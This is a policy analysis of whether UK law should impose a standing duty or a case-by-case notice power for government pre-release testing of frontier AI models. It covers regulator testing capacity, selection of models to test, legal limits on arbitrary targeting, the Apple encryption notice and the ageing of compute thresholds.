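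AISI evaluated more than 30 models in its first two years, or about 15 a year, according to the July 2026 annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026). The rate of pre-release tests must have been lower, because some of those models were already on the market when AISI tested them.

The time AISI needs for each model is much harder to estimate. Its July 2026 experiment on agents ran for four days, but that excludes the weeks or months staff may have spent building the tests and studying the results. At the other extreme, if 100 specialists did nothing but test 15 models a year, each model would take nearly seven person-years. The true figure must be well below that, since the same people also research new safeguards and write testing software.

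A count of models also doesn't show how tests differ. AISI's trends report covers cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025). Specialists in one of these fields can't simply replace specialists in another. A regulator might have enough cyber security specialists to test twelve models a year but only enough biologists to test six.

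Extra money may not fix this quickly. AISI pays less than private companies. It has still recruited very good people, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching them. Khan reaches a similar conclusion about CAISI, the American equivalent. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so CAISI's main shortages would be expert staff and secure facilities for classified work. Special hiring rules would let it recruit faster but wouldn't close the pay gap with industry.

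Many of the best candidates have worked for the companies whose models they would test. For example, AISI's chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team. A law barring former employees from testing their old company's models would be a sensible precaution, but it would leave the regulator with fewer people for each test. Because there are so few frontier labs, this could affect a large share of the work.

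### Choosing twelve models out of forty

No realistic budget would let AISI test every release thoroughly, so someone has to choose which models to test. Suppose developers release 40 models a year, and four of them have a serious capability that nobody has disclosed, such as an unusual ability to break into power stations. The regulator can test 12 models, and a test always reveals the capability.

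If the regulator chooses at random, each model has a 12 in 40 chance of being tested. On average, the regulator will find 4 × 12/40 = 1.2 of the four dangerous models, and it has a 22% chance of finding none.

Now suppose the regulator has a warning sign, such as a large increase in training compute. The sign flags ten of the 40 releases, and those ten include three of the four dangerous ones. The regulator tests all ten, then picks two at random from the other 30, which contain the fourth. On average it finds

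3 + 2 × 1/30 ≈ 3.1.

The same number of tests now finds more than two and a half times as many dangerous models. The benefit depends entirely on the quality of the sign:

| Dangerous models among the ten flagged | Average number found with twelve tests |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 0.3 |

A sign that picks out only one of the four is no better than chance, and one that picks out none is much worse. The regulator could easily miss all four if it looked only for large training runs and the new danger came from a fine-tuning method that needs little compute.

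Developers may also learn what the regulator looks for. A company that kept its model just below the warning level would face a 1 in 15 chance of a test, compared with 3 in 10 under random choice. The regulator could double the company's chance of being tested by testing eight of the flagged models and four of the others. It would then find about 2.5 dangerous models on average instead of 3.1, a fairly large loss in exchange for making its tests harder to predict.

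So far, the calculation gives the same result for standing duties and access notices. Under a duty, the regulator receives 40 models and tests twelve. Under a notice power, it demands access to only those twelve. If it uses the same warning sign to choose them, it finds 3.1 dangerous models either way. The regulator can have access to every model without testing them all, and the UK already makes a similar distinction when it screens company takeovers under the National Security and Investment Act 2021.

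The results differ when the regulator hasn't heard of a model. Suppose one of the three flagged dangerous models would have launched without warning. Under a notice power, the regulator can test the nine flagged models it knows about, two of which are dangerous, and three of the other 30. It finds 2.1 dangerous models on average. Under a duty that developers obey, it still finds 3.1. Even with enough staff to test every model it knew about, the regulator would find three dangerous models under the notice power and all four under the duty.

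A duty also lets the regulator give all 40 models a short automated check before deciding which to test fully, an advantage the basic example leaves out. AISI already has Inspect, an open-source platform for running evaluations. If each check took a twentieth of the effort of a full test, checking all 40 would take as much effort as two of the twelve full tests. The remaining ten tests would find all four dangerous models if the checks correctly identified them. If the checks did no better than the original warning sign, the regulator would find three, so it would lose very little by trying them.

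With case-by-case notices, the regulator has to choose which models to examine mostly from outside information. It could demand brief access to all 40 models, but that would in effect be a standing duty, with a separate notice to prepare for each model.

### The Building Safety Regulator

England's recent experience with tall buildings is a warning about universal requirements. After the Grenfell Tower fire in 2017, Parliament created the Building Safety Regulator to oversee what the law calls higher-risk buildings, roughly those of seven storeys or 18 metres and above. Since October 2023, developers have needed its approval before building one or doing many kinds of work on an existing one. The industry calls this stage "gateway 2".

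*The Building (Higher-Risk Buildings Procedures) (England) Regulations 2023* give the regulator 12 weeks to decide a valid application for a new building, or longer if the applicant agrees in writing. The limit for work on existing buildings is eight weeks, according to Inside Housing's *New guidance published for developers of higher-risk buildings*.

The Building Safety Regulator has missed these targets by a wide margin. A House of Lords committee heard repeated complaints of decisions taking more than nine months and called the timeline "unacceptable" (Tuahene, 2025, *Delays caused by Building Safety Regulator approvals leave leaseholders unsafe, say Lords*). Some of those waiting lived in buildings with dangerous cladding, so the regulator's checks were delaying work to make their homes safer.

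Waiting times have since fallen but remain well above the statutory periods. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) gives these medians for the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026:

| Type of work | Statutory period | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| New buildings and conversions | 12 weeks | 20 weeks |
| External repairs, such as replacing cladding | 8 weeks | 32 weeks |
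| Internal refurbishment | 8 weeks | 30 weeks |

The figure for external repairs makes current performance look worse than it is, because the regulator has been clearing old cases. Applications submitted in 2026 have taken 22 to 26 weeks, which is still about three times the statutory period.

A shortage of staff was part of the problem, but the requirement also covered a great deal of minor work. Of the 1,505 live cases on 28 June 2026, 952 concerned internal works, according to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data April to June 2026* (2026). The same inspectors and engineers might have to assess both a refurbished flat and a new tower. The Construction Index's *Building Safety Regulator delays unacceptable says Lords committee* (2025) reports that the committee recommended taking smaller works out of the process.

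Poor applications added to the delays. Between April and June 2026, the regulator decided 237 applications for internal works, while another 299 were invalid or withdrawn by applicants. The regulator says well-prepared applications move about 50% faster than poor ones. But the regulator was partly responsible for the problem, since the Lords committee found that its guidance had not been clear enough.

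As one remedy, the regulator set up an Innovation Unit in August 2025, which brings specialists together in one team. The unit's median approval time fell from 43 weeks to 22 within a year, according to Specification Online's *Building control approvals at 82% as BSR continues to streamline assessments* (2026). The regulator also recruited more staff, brought in outside engineers and inspectors, and issued new guidance on how much detail an application needs.

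Although the Building Safety Regulator had a duty to decide every application, it also had to choose which to deal with first. By October 2025 it was giving priority to new buildings, with a further focus on repairs, according to its *Building control approval application data October 2025* (2025).

Even after these changes, the total queue grew to 1,687 live applications on 1 November 2026, about 12% more than in late June, according to BCIS's *Latest building control approval application data* (2026). A new levy on developers, which began on 1 October, explains some of the increase. Applications for higher-risk buildings rose from 17 in July to 64 in September as companies tried to apply before the levy began, then fell to six in October. An AI access law could cause a similar rush if AI developers launched models early to avoid it.

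The most useful lesson for AI is that an access duty should not cover every minor update, because the regulator could then spend most of its time processing models that hardly differ from earlier ones. The regulator would also need to tell developers clearly what to deliver, because a missing document or a faulty connection would waste the time of the few people who can run the tests.

Gateway 2 requires the building regulator's approval, so an overworked regulator delays construction. Under a duty that required only access, however, an overworked AI regulator would let models go on sale untested. A long queue of apartment blocks awaiting approval is therefore good evidence that the AI regulator might not finish its tests, though it is poor evidence that an access duty would hold up AI releases.

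An AI regulator might also receive only a few dozen models in a year, whereas the building regulator received 677 new applications for new buildings, external repairs and internal works in the 12 weeks to 28 June 2026. A few extra teams could therefore make a large difference to the AI regulator. But the building regulator could borrow people from established professions. Of those who had worked on its applications, 152 were its own staff and 493 came from outside organisations. There is no comparable supply of people who can test whether a frontier model could help build a biological weapon. Specialist British firms such as Apollo Research and Faculty AI could take on some of the work if the law let AISI share developers' models with them.

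### Does a duty bring its own funding?

Khan points out that the automatic release in OpenAI's design weakens the compulsory test most when the tester is busiest. A government could make the law nearly meaningless without changing it by freezing the tester's recruitment.

Supporters of a standing duty can reply that passing it into law forces the government to pay for the work. Ministers can easily put off funding for voluntary tests, but they would be embarrassed if companies delivered models as the law required and nobody was available to examine them.

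The building regulator offers some support for this reply, because its resources did grow after it was given the duty, though the serious improvement came almost two years after the regime began. The Lords committee's inquiry began in June 2025, when complaints about the regulator were at their height, according to Parry (2025), in *House of Lords Committee publishes report on better regulation for high-risk buildings*. The Innovation Unit followed two months later. The number of people working on applications in a given week rose from 296 in early April 2026 to 335 in late June, with a peak of 377 in between.

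However, much of the pressure came from people hurt by the delays. Builders couldn't start work, leaseholders faced higher costs, and the government risked missing its target of 1.5 million new homes, as Socotec Building Control notes. An access duty with automatic release would produce much less pressure of this kind. If AISI were too busy to finish its tests, the developer would launch on schedule and have no reason to complain, and the public would bear the risk without seeing any backlog.

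The £120 million for AISI also weakens the argument that only a duty can secure funding, since ministers found the money while declining to make access compulsory. Security worries and AISI's reputation were apparently enough. A duty might still make future cuts harder to defend.

Khan suggests two ways to strengthen a compulsory test. Congress could match CAISI's funding to the number of evaluations, or replace automatic release with a time-limited extension. The extension would help when several models arrived together. OpenAI and Anthropic launched three models on one day in September. A regulator that could test twelve models a year would need a quarter of its annual capacity to test them. Another two or three weeks might let it finish all three.

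An extension would do little about a permanent shortage of testing capacity. If 40 models arrived each year, the regulator could test only twelve, and every model had to wait for its test, 28 would be waiting by the end of the first year. At one test a month, the next model to arrive would wait more than two years. A fixed extension would prevent this queue, but it would also delay many models that the regulator still had no time to test. An extension therefore makes sense only for models the regulator has chosen to examine.

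The better remedy is to match the regulator's budget to its work, although the law would have to define that work. Parliament could require a quick check of every model and a full test of a stated minimum number, since funding full tests of all 40 would be expensive and probably wasteful. It could charge developers a fee to cover the cost. If a full test cost £1 million, for example, twelve would cost £12 million, or £0.3 million for each of the 40 releases.

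A regulator with a notice power has the same limit on capacity, but the shortage is harder to see. If it can test twelve models, it can serve twelve notices, meet every deadline and appear fully effective. If a budget cut reduced its capacity to six, it could serve six notices and appear just as effective. Under a standing duty, the regulator could publish how many models it had received, how many it had tested and how many had launched before it finished. The building regulator already publishes similar figures, and the trade press reports them. A regulator with only a notice power could publish how many notices it had served, but it couldn't count the models it didn't know about.

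## The risk of arbitrary or political targeting

A regulator that can test only 12 of 40 models has to choose which ones. If it works by notice, it also chooses which companies have to give access, and an official or minister could use that choice to punish one company or favour another. A standing duty leaves much less room for this.

### When selection becomes arbitrary

Arbitrary targeting means choosing whom to burden for a reason unrelated to the purpose of the power, or for no reason at all. In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), a ruling on facial recognition, the High Court quotes a judge's description of arbitrary decisions as ones based on "whim, caprice, malice or predilection". Selecting developers by risk also treats them unequally, but for reasons that concern the model, such as how much computing power went into it, what its predecessor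 could do, or whether anyone will be able to download it. Choosing a few models by lottery isn't arbitrary in this sense either, because nobody's preferences affect the draw.

Suppose two developers plan to launch equally capable models in the same week, and the regulator serves a notice on only one. It could justify this if it had staff to test only one model and chose the only one with downloadable weights, or if the other developer had already agreed to give access. If the regulator had no reason, the choice would be arbitrary even if nobody meant harm.

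If a chief executive criticises the technology minister in a newspaper on Monday and the company receives a notice on Thursday, the timing is suspicious but proves little, since the regulator may have been preparing the notice for weeks. The test is whether the regulator would have served the notice without the criticism. A draft of the notice from the previous month would be good evidence that it would have.

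A decision to spare a company is harder to detect, because no notice is issued. A regulator might leave a developer's new model alone because the developer is about to spend £2 billion on a British data centre, but the investment is no evidence that the model is safe. Ministers might reply that growth is in the public interest too. Many British regulators have a statutory duty to consider economic growth, and if Parliament extended that duty to this regulator, the company's lawyers could argue that the investment was relevant. Parliament could prevent this by barring the regulator from considering growth when it decides who receives a notice.

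### What the courts would require

English courts control such decisions through judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it chose well. The leading case on improper reasons is the House of Lords' *Padfield and Others v. Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food and Others* (1968). Dairy farmers in south-east England complained that, because they were close to their customers, the national milk board should pay them a larger premium over farmers in the far west. The minister could refer their complaint to a committee of investigation but refused, and an official claimed that the minister had "unfettered discretion". Lord Reid rejected that claim, reasoning that Parliament grants a discretion to promote the purposes of an Act and a minister may not use it to frustrate them.

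If the purpose of an access law were to find dangerous capabilities before release, a notice meant to punish a critic would therefore be unlawful, however broadly the power was worded. *Padfield* is also relevant when a regulator spares a company, because the farmers in that case were challenging a refusal to act. Lord Reid thought that fear of later embarrassment would "plainly be a bad reason" for refusing, and that a minister could not escape review by giving no reasons. A rival that had received a notice might be able to challenge the decision to spare the investor, if it could find evidence of favouritism.

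The farmers' win only required the minister to decide again. He then referred the complaint to the committee, which agreed with the farmers, but he still declined to change the prices. A developer that got a notice overturned might likewise receive another a week later, with better reasons.

A minister might also threaten a notice to get something other than access. In *Congreve v Secretary of State for the Home Office* (1976), the Home Office told people who had bought £12 television licences before a price rise to pay another £6 or lose them. The Court of Appeal held that this was an abuse of the power to revoke licences, because Parliament had given the Home Office no power to demand the money. Threatening a developer with a notice unless it built a data centre in Wales would probably be unlawful for the same reason. AISI could more safely mention a possible notice when asking for voluntary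 access, since the power is meant to secure access. But if the Act did not let the regulator demand a model's weights, threatening a notice to obtain them would be risky.

A regulator can reduce suspicion by publishing criteria in advance, as ministers must before they call in company takeovers for review. *British Oxygen* (1971) concerns how strictly a public body may apply such a policy. The Board of Trade gave grants for industrial equipment but refused them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each, so it received no grant for them. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, holding that a public body with discretion can adopt a policy precise enough to work like a rule, provided it will listen to anyone with something new to say.

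An AI regulator could therefore announce that it would serve a notice on the developer of every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would have to listen to a developer who objected that its model only forecast the weather, but it could quickly dismiss an objection based on a promise to be careful, since any developer could make that promise.

In *Lumba* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the Home Office had unlawfully detained two foreign prisoners by departing from its published policy. That policy presumed that the Home Office would release foreign prisoners who had finished their sentences and were awaiting deportation. Between April 2006 and September 2008, officials secretly applied a different policy and kept nearly all of them in detention. The court awarded the two claimants only nominal damages because the Home Office could lawfully have detained them under the published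 policy.

Under *Lumba*, an AI regulator that had promised to prioritise open-weight models would need a good reason to pass one over and serve a notice on a critic's closed model instead. A secret list of companies to leave alone would be unlawful if it contradicted the published criteria. *Lumba* would protect developers less if the regulator's published policy were too vague to contradict.

The UK Supreme Court's decision in *R (on the application of Gallaher Group Ltd and others)* (2018) makes it harder for a developer to win a challenge simply by showing that a similar company was not targeted. The Office of Fair Trading, then the competition regulator, had settled with several companies it accused of breaking competition law. It had assured one of them, TM Retail, that it would benefit if other companies appealed successfully. When six did, the regulator repaid TM Retail's penalty but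 not Gallaher's. The Supreme Court ruled against Gallaher, holding that English law has no separate principle of equal treatment. According to the summary in *Administrative Law Principles* (Goudie, 2018), inconsistency generally matters as part of whether a decision was rational.

If a developer received a notice and a rival with an equally capable model did not, the developer would therefore have to show that the regulator had no rational reason for treating them differently. A regulator with only enough staff to test one model would still need a relevant reason for choosing that model, or a fair method of choosing, such as a lottery.

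In *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), the UK Supreme Court ruled in favour of an Iranian bank that the Treasury had singled out. The Treasury had banned British financial firms from dealing with the bank because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The judges held by five votes to four that singling it out was arbitrary and irrational, because comparable banks posed the same risk. They also held, by six to three, that the Treasury should have let the bank respond before imposing the ban.

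An AI regulator could justify singling out one model more easily than the Treasury could justify singling out one bank. Testing one model is useful even if nobody tests its rival, whereas banning one bank achieves little if others can do the same business. An access notice also does far less damage than exclusion from London's financial markets. But a general trend in frontier models would not explain why the regulator chose one over another. A British law could therefore go further than the EU AI Act's duty to give reasons, by requiring reasons specific to the chosen model.

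The breadth of the power could itself be a problem. In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that the rules for police cameras that compared faces in public with a watchlist left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras. This breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows interference with the right to respect for private life only "in accordance with the law". In April 2026 the High Court upheld the Metropolitan Police's revised policy for the same technology. That policy allows three defined uses, sets criteria for the watchlist and requires senior approval. The claimants were set to appeal, according to *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026).

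A demand for an AI model affects a company's property and trade secrets more than anyone's private life, so *Bridges* would not apply directly to most access notices. But the Convention also protects property, and any interference with property must have a legal basis that guards against arbitrary decisions. The court in *Bridges* was prepared to accept that more intrusive measures need more precise rules. On that approach, a power to copy a model's weights would need more precise rules than a power to use the model through an API for a week.

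Courts would rarely rule on a challenge to a notice before the model launched. The Treasury made its direction against Bank Mellat in October 2009, and the Supreme Court set it aside in June 2013. A 30-day access notice issued at the same time as the direction would have expired more than three and a half years before that ruling. Such rulings would protect developers mainly by making officials more careful, because they would know a judge might later examine their reasons.

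### The secret notice to Apple

A company can't compare its treatment with a rival's if the government keeps its notices secret. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can serve a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to help with investigations. The government does not publish these notices, and recipients are not allowed to disclose them, according to *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, the campaign group Privacy International's page on its own legal case.

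On 7 February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received a notice the previous month. According to a summary of the report in an April 2025 judgment of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance powers, the notice allegedly required a blanket ability to view fully encrypted material, including that of users outside Britain. Apple's Advanced Data Protection feature keeps the keys to most iCloud data on users' own devices so that Apple can't read it. Apple withdrew the feature from British customers later in February.

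President Trump compared Britain's demand to Apple to something one hears about with China, and Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, expressed "grave concern" and ordered a legal review (Martin 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' encrypted data (JURIST, *UK withdraws Apple data access mandate amidst pressure from US*). Newspapers then reported a second notice, apparently limited to users in Britain. The tribunal dismissed Apple's original challenge on a technicality, and Figueiredo (2026), in *End of Apple’s UK encryption dispute sheds little light*, noted that the case had given other companies little guidance on how the government uses the power.

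Apple brought a new challenge, and on 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed for the first time that the government had given Apple a notice. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the government had failed to show that confirming the notice would damage national security. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties are aiming for a hearing in the first half of 2027. New British users still could not turn on Advanced Data Protection two days after the judgment.

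No public evidence shows that the Home Office chose Apple for a bad reason. Apple had a feature that put data beyond the reach of investigators, which is relevant to the purpose of the power. But outsiders could not tell whether companies with similar features had also received notices. In February 2026 the ICO's freedom of information ruling *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) upheld the department's refusal even to say whether it held information about the notice.

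The secrecy also restricted Apple more than the government. In public, the government would neither confirm nor deny the notice, but the tribunal inferred that the government side had authorised the briefings behind reports in The Times and the Financial Times. Officials could therefore put their case to journalists while Apple was legally barred from replying. By the time of the ruling, the judges said, "anyone with even a passing interest" knew about the order (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*).

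Access notices would need some confidentiality, because they might reveal a launch date or a weakness in a model's safeguards that criminals could use. The tribunal accepted that publishing everything about Apple's notice would damage national security. But none of this requires a regulator to keep its choice of companies secret for years. Parliament could require it to publish the recipient's name and a short reason for the notice within 30 days of the model's launch, and let it keep the technical details private.

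Names alone would not reveal much favouritism, because there are so few companies. Suppose two developers release five similar models each in a year, and the regulator serves three notices, all on the same company. If it had drawn three of the ten models at random, the chance of all three belonging to that company would be

(5/10) × (4/9) × (3/8) = 1/12.

A chance of about 8% is too high to prove bias. If the same thing happened the next year, the chance of both results would be 1 in 144, and the regulator would need to explain its choices. By then the less favoured developer would have given access six times, so publishing the reasons for each notice would be more useful than waiting for a pattern.

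### Would a general duty be easier to defend to Washington?

If a regulator served a notice on OpenAI alone, an American president could easily present it as an attack on an American company. A standing duty would let British ministers reply that the same rule bound Google DeepMind in London, Mistral in Paris and any Chinese developer above the threshold that sold to British customers. Ministers would also have less to bargain with, because they can withdraw a notice in an afternoon but would need Parliament to lift a duty, unless the Act let them grant exemptions.

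A duty could still be selective in effect. Smith points out that Britain has no domestic developer of general-purpose models, so a high threshold would cover mostly American companies however the duty was worded. Britain's digital services tax is a discouraging precedent. It applied to technology businesses of any nationality above certain revenue levels, but the US Trade Representative still concluded in January 2021 that it discriminated against American companies.

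The Apple case also supports a general duty less than it first seems to. In 2025 Washington secured a concession over Americans' data, and Britain then reportedly narrowed its demand to British users while still aiming it at Apple. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a change Britain made only after losing the earlier dispute. If that account is right, Washington cared more about the effect on Americans than about Apple being singled out. Avoiding delays to American launches and keeping sensitive model weights in the United States would then matter more in an AI law than treating every developer alike.

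A notice power lets ministers avoid a dispute with Washington. During the September hold, a regulator could have waited until October to demand the three models, though it would have lost the chance to test them before release. Under a standing duty with no exemptions, OpenAI and Anthropic would have broken British law by complying with the hold request, and the regulator would have had to decide whether to penalise them.

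The regulator's reasons would determine whether it could lawfully wait. Avoiding embarrassment is a bad reason under *Padfield*, but a serious threat to public safety can be a good one. In 2006 the Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into BAE Systems' arms deals with Saudi Arabia after Saudi officials threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism. The House of Lords held in 2008 that this was lawful, because the office's director had judged that British lives were at risk. An AI regulator could probably hold back a notice if the United States credibly threatened to stop sharing intelligence. It would have a much weaker case if a minister only wanted a trade meeting to go more smoothly.

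This kind of discretion also encourages foreign governments to lobby ministers. Once the White House knew that a British minister could hold back a notice, it would have a reason to ask before every important launch, and a minister who had agreed once would find it awkward to refuse the next time. A standing duty with a narrow exemption might be easier to manage. A minister could suspend the duty for one model on national security grounds, but would have to tell Parliament soon afterwards.

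### Lobbying and favouritism

A notice power gives companies a reason to lobby before every release. Large developers have staff who already meet ministers and officials and can mention a planned investment without asking for anything in return. A start-up with ten employees has no such opportunity. Even an honest regulator might gradually come to trust the companies it met most often and send more notices to the others.

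Under a standing duty, companies would focus their lobbying on the definition of who is in scope. Suppose a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cover a company that trains its models with 1.2 × 10²⁶. If the company persuaded ministers to raise the threshold to 1.5 × 10²⁶, it would escape the duty on every release until its models grew enough to cross the new threshold or the law changed. That would benefit the company far more than avoiding one notice. But MPs could see the new figure, ask which companies it helped and demand evidence for it, whereas they might never hear about a notice that the regulator decided not to send.

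Companies can also lobby for more regulation. An established developer that already works with AISI might welcome a demanding duty if it would cost a new competitor proportionately more. OpenAI and Anthropic both support compulsory scrutiny, but neither is neutral about where the threshold should be.

If ministers set the threshold by secondary legislation, they could set it so that it covered only one company. The courts would probably treat that as a decision against the company. The Treasury also used secondary legislation to ban Bank Mellat, and the UK Supreme Court treated the ban as a decision against an identifiable company that deserved a hearing. Courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament in the same way, so a company that Parliament singled out in the Act itself would have much less protection.

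A standing duty also leaves the regulator to decide which models to test and which breaches to punish. The regulator could let a favoured company deliver its model two weeks late and fine a critic for the same delay. This would be easier to spot than a failure to issue a notice if the regulator had to publish when each model was due and when it arrived.

If an independent regulator made these decisions, a minister would find it harder to retaliate against a critic, though ministers would probably still appoint the regulator's head and set its budget. Parliament could also require the regulator to record any contact with ministers about a particular company and to publicly disclose its meetings with developers. A journalist could then see that a company had met the regulator a week before the regulator decided not to require access to the company's model.

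## Keeping up as models change

A standing duty's wording is fixed in advance, which leaves officials little room for favouritism but also means the duty can go out of date. A threshold that covered the most dangerous models when Parliament voted on it may no longer do so two years later.

### What the EU and California thresholds cover

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ training operations, was still in force in September 2026. California's SB 53, a law on transparency and incident reporting that took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), developers above that threshold have extra duties if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Neither law requires developers to give a government access before every release, but a British access duty could use either compute threshold.

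The research group Epoch AI has identified 33 models that probably took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. Its list stops around the middle of 2025, so it is a poor guide to the models now on sale, but it shows which models each threshold would cover. The list includes GPT-4, from March 2023, at about 2.1 × 10²⁵, and Inflection-2, from later that year, at about 1.0 × 10²⁵. If a company trained a model on that scale today and it performed no better than GPT-4, a duty with the EU's threshold would still require access to it, even though testers would learn very little.

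The same duty would miss some better models. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini probably took less than 10²⁵ operations, although both were much better than GPT-4 at mathematics. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text), using 37 billion parameters at a time. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴,

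or a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3, and in January 2025 R1 roughly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model in mathematics.

California's threshold would cover far fewer of the models on Epoch AI's list. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10²⁶, and the estimate for Opus 4 is speculative, with a range from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. When Epoch AI infers training compute from a model's test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator relying on outside estimates often couldn't tell whether a model was in scope.

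More efficient training makes any fixed compute threshold less useful. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by between 3 and 60 times a year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take 10²⁵ in about two years at the slower rate, or in less than seven months at the faster one.

Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing power of the original training. Other gains need no further training, because a model often does better when it reasons for longer or makes many attempts at a problem. In Ansari's hypothetical example, a capability that would normally take 10²⁶ training operations might take only 10²⁴ if the model did more work on each answer. None of the thresholds Ansari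 examined accounts for this kind of gain.

These are reasons to lower the threshold, but the growing number of models is a good reason to raise it. Epoch AI projected that there would be about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. That averages at least 57 new models a year, while AISI has been evaluating about 15 a year. France and Germany have pushed for a higher EU threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). A higher threshold would exclude more harmless models, but also more of the small, efficient ones that can be dangerous. No single number can solve both problems, so Ansari seems right that computing thresholds are useful only for a first screening.

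A capability threshold like the one Anthropic suggests would last longer. But the tests would still need updating, because newer tools may let a model succeed at tasks it used to fail.

### How quickly the law can change

Parliament can amend the Act, ministers can change the threshold by secondary legislation if the Act lets them, or a regulator with a notice power can simply demand access to the model that worries it. Recent British examples give a rough idea of how long each takes:

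| Route | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Act | Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025 | Nearly 13 months, and not yet law on 6 December 2026 |
| Short amending Act | Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 | Five and a half months from introduction |
| Emergency Act | Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 | One day |
| Ordinary regulations | Thresholds for the largest platforms under the Online Safety Act | 16 months after the Act, including about ten weeks after ministers put the draft to Parliament |
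| Emergency regulations | England's first Covid lockdown, March 2020 | In force as soon as the minister made them |
| Notice | Urgent assessment notice under the Data Protection Act | Seven days before the recipient must comply |

The emergency examples are poor guides to AI thresholds. Parliament met on a Saturday to pass the steel Act because ministers feared that the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe would close. Ministers would struggle to create the same urgency over a computing threshold unless a model had already done serious harm. The online safety thresholds are the closest comparison, because whether a company has extra duties also depends on a number, in that case its number of users. Ofcom's research and advice and the ministers' decision took up most of the 16 months, and Parliament took comparatively little.

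A regulator can send a notice quickly and still wait months for a response. Ofcom demanded information from 4chan, an American message board, in April 2025, and in October it fined the company £20,000 for still not answering. A frontier developer with British customers has more to lose than 4chan, but even an urgent notice takes at least seven days, and other cases can take far longer.

The faster routes involve less scrutiny. MPs and peers can question each clause of a bill, take evidence and change the wording. They can normally only accept or reject regulations, and the Commons last rejected a set in 1979. The lockdown regulations took effect an hour and a half before ministers laid them before Parliament, and the Commons didn't debate them until May. Parliament has no vote on a notice. The company that receives it can challenge it in court, but rivals and the public may not know it exists.

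Less scrutiny also makes lobbying easier. Khan observes that an "adaptive" institution also has discretion, and that a body that revises its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable company. Khan's remedy is to hold a public consultation and give reasons for each change, which takes time. If ministers consulted properly, the Tony Blair Institute's plan to leave thresholds to later decisions would save less time than it might seem to.

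The EU's experience suggests that a faster route doesn't guarantee faster change. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to update the threshold when necessary. The Commission can do this without a new Act, although the European Parliament and the member states can object. In July 2025 the Commission was planning to brief member states on an update. Its priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). But by April it had not committed to a change, even though experts and governments had urged one (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

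Meanwhile, the EU amended the Act for other reasons. The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, and the Council and Parliament adopted them on 29 May 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing since updated. Amending the Act is the slower legal route, but it took only about six months. The faster route had produced no new threshold by September, more than a year after the Commission began planning an update. Disagreement over whether to raise the threshold probably explains more of that delay than the procedure does.

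California has no fast way to update SB 53's definitions. Its Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to change them, but only the legislature can do so. New laws there usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, after the Hugging Face hack in July, it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). If legislators passed an ordinary bill to do this in 2027, it would take effect in January 2028, about 16 months after the request.

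### A model that changes every month

Suppose a developer updates its model monthly, and each update scores 10% higher than the last on a test of hacking skill. If the law required new access only when an update was at least 25% better than the version before it, none of these updates would qualify. Yet after twelve updates, the model would score about three times as high as the original (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1).

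Parliament could avoid this by requiring each update to be compared with the last version the regulator received. The third update would then trigger the duty, because 1.1³ ≈ 1.33, and the developer would give access four times a year.

A trigger based on training compute would work badly here. If each update used 1% of the original training compute, a developer could release 24 updates without reaching a 25% increase. The trigger should also cover changes that involve no training, such as giving the model new tools, letting it work on a task for longer, or weakening its safeguards.

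The law would still have to specify how large a change must be to count, and the developer would usually be the first to judge whether a change was large enough. Such definitions can take a long time to settle. Khan points out that the United States passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, and four years later still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

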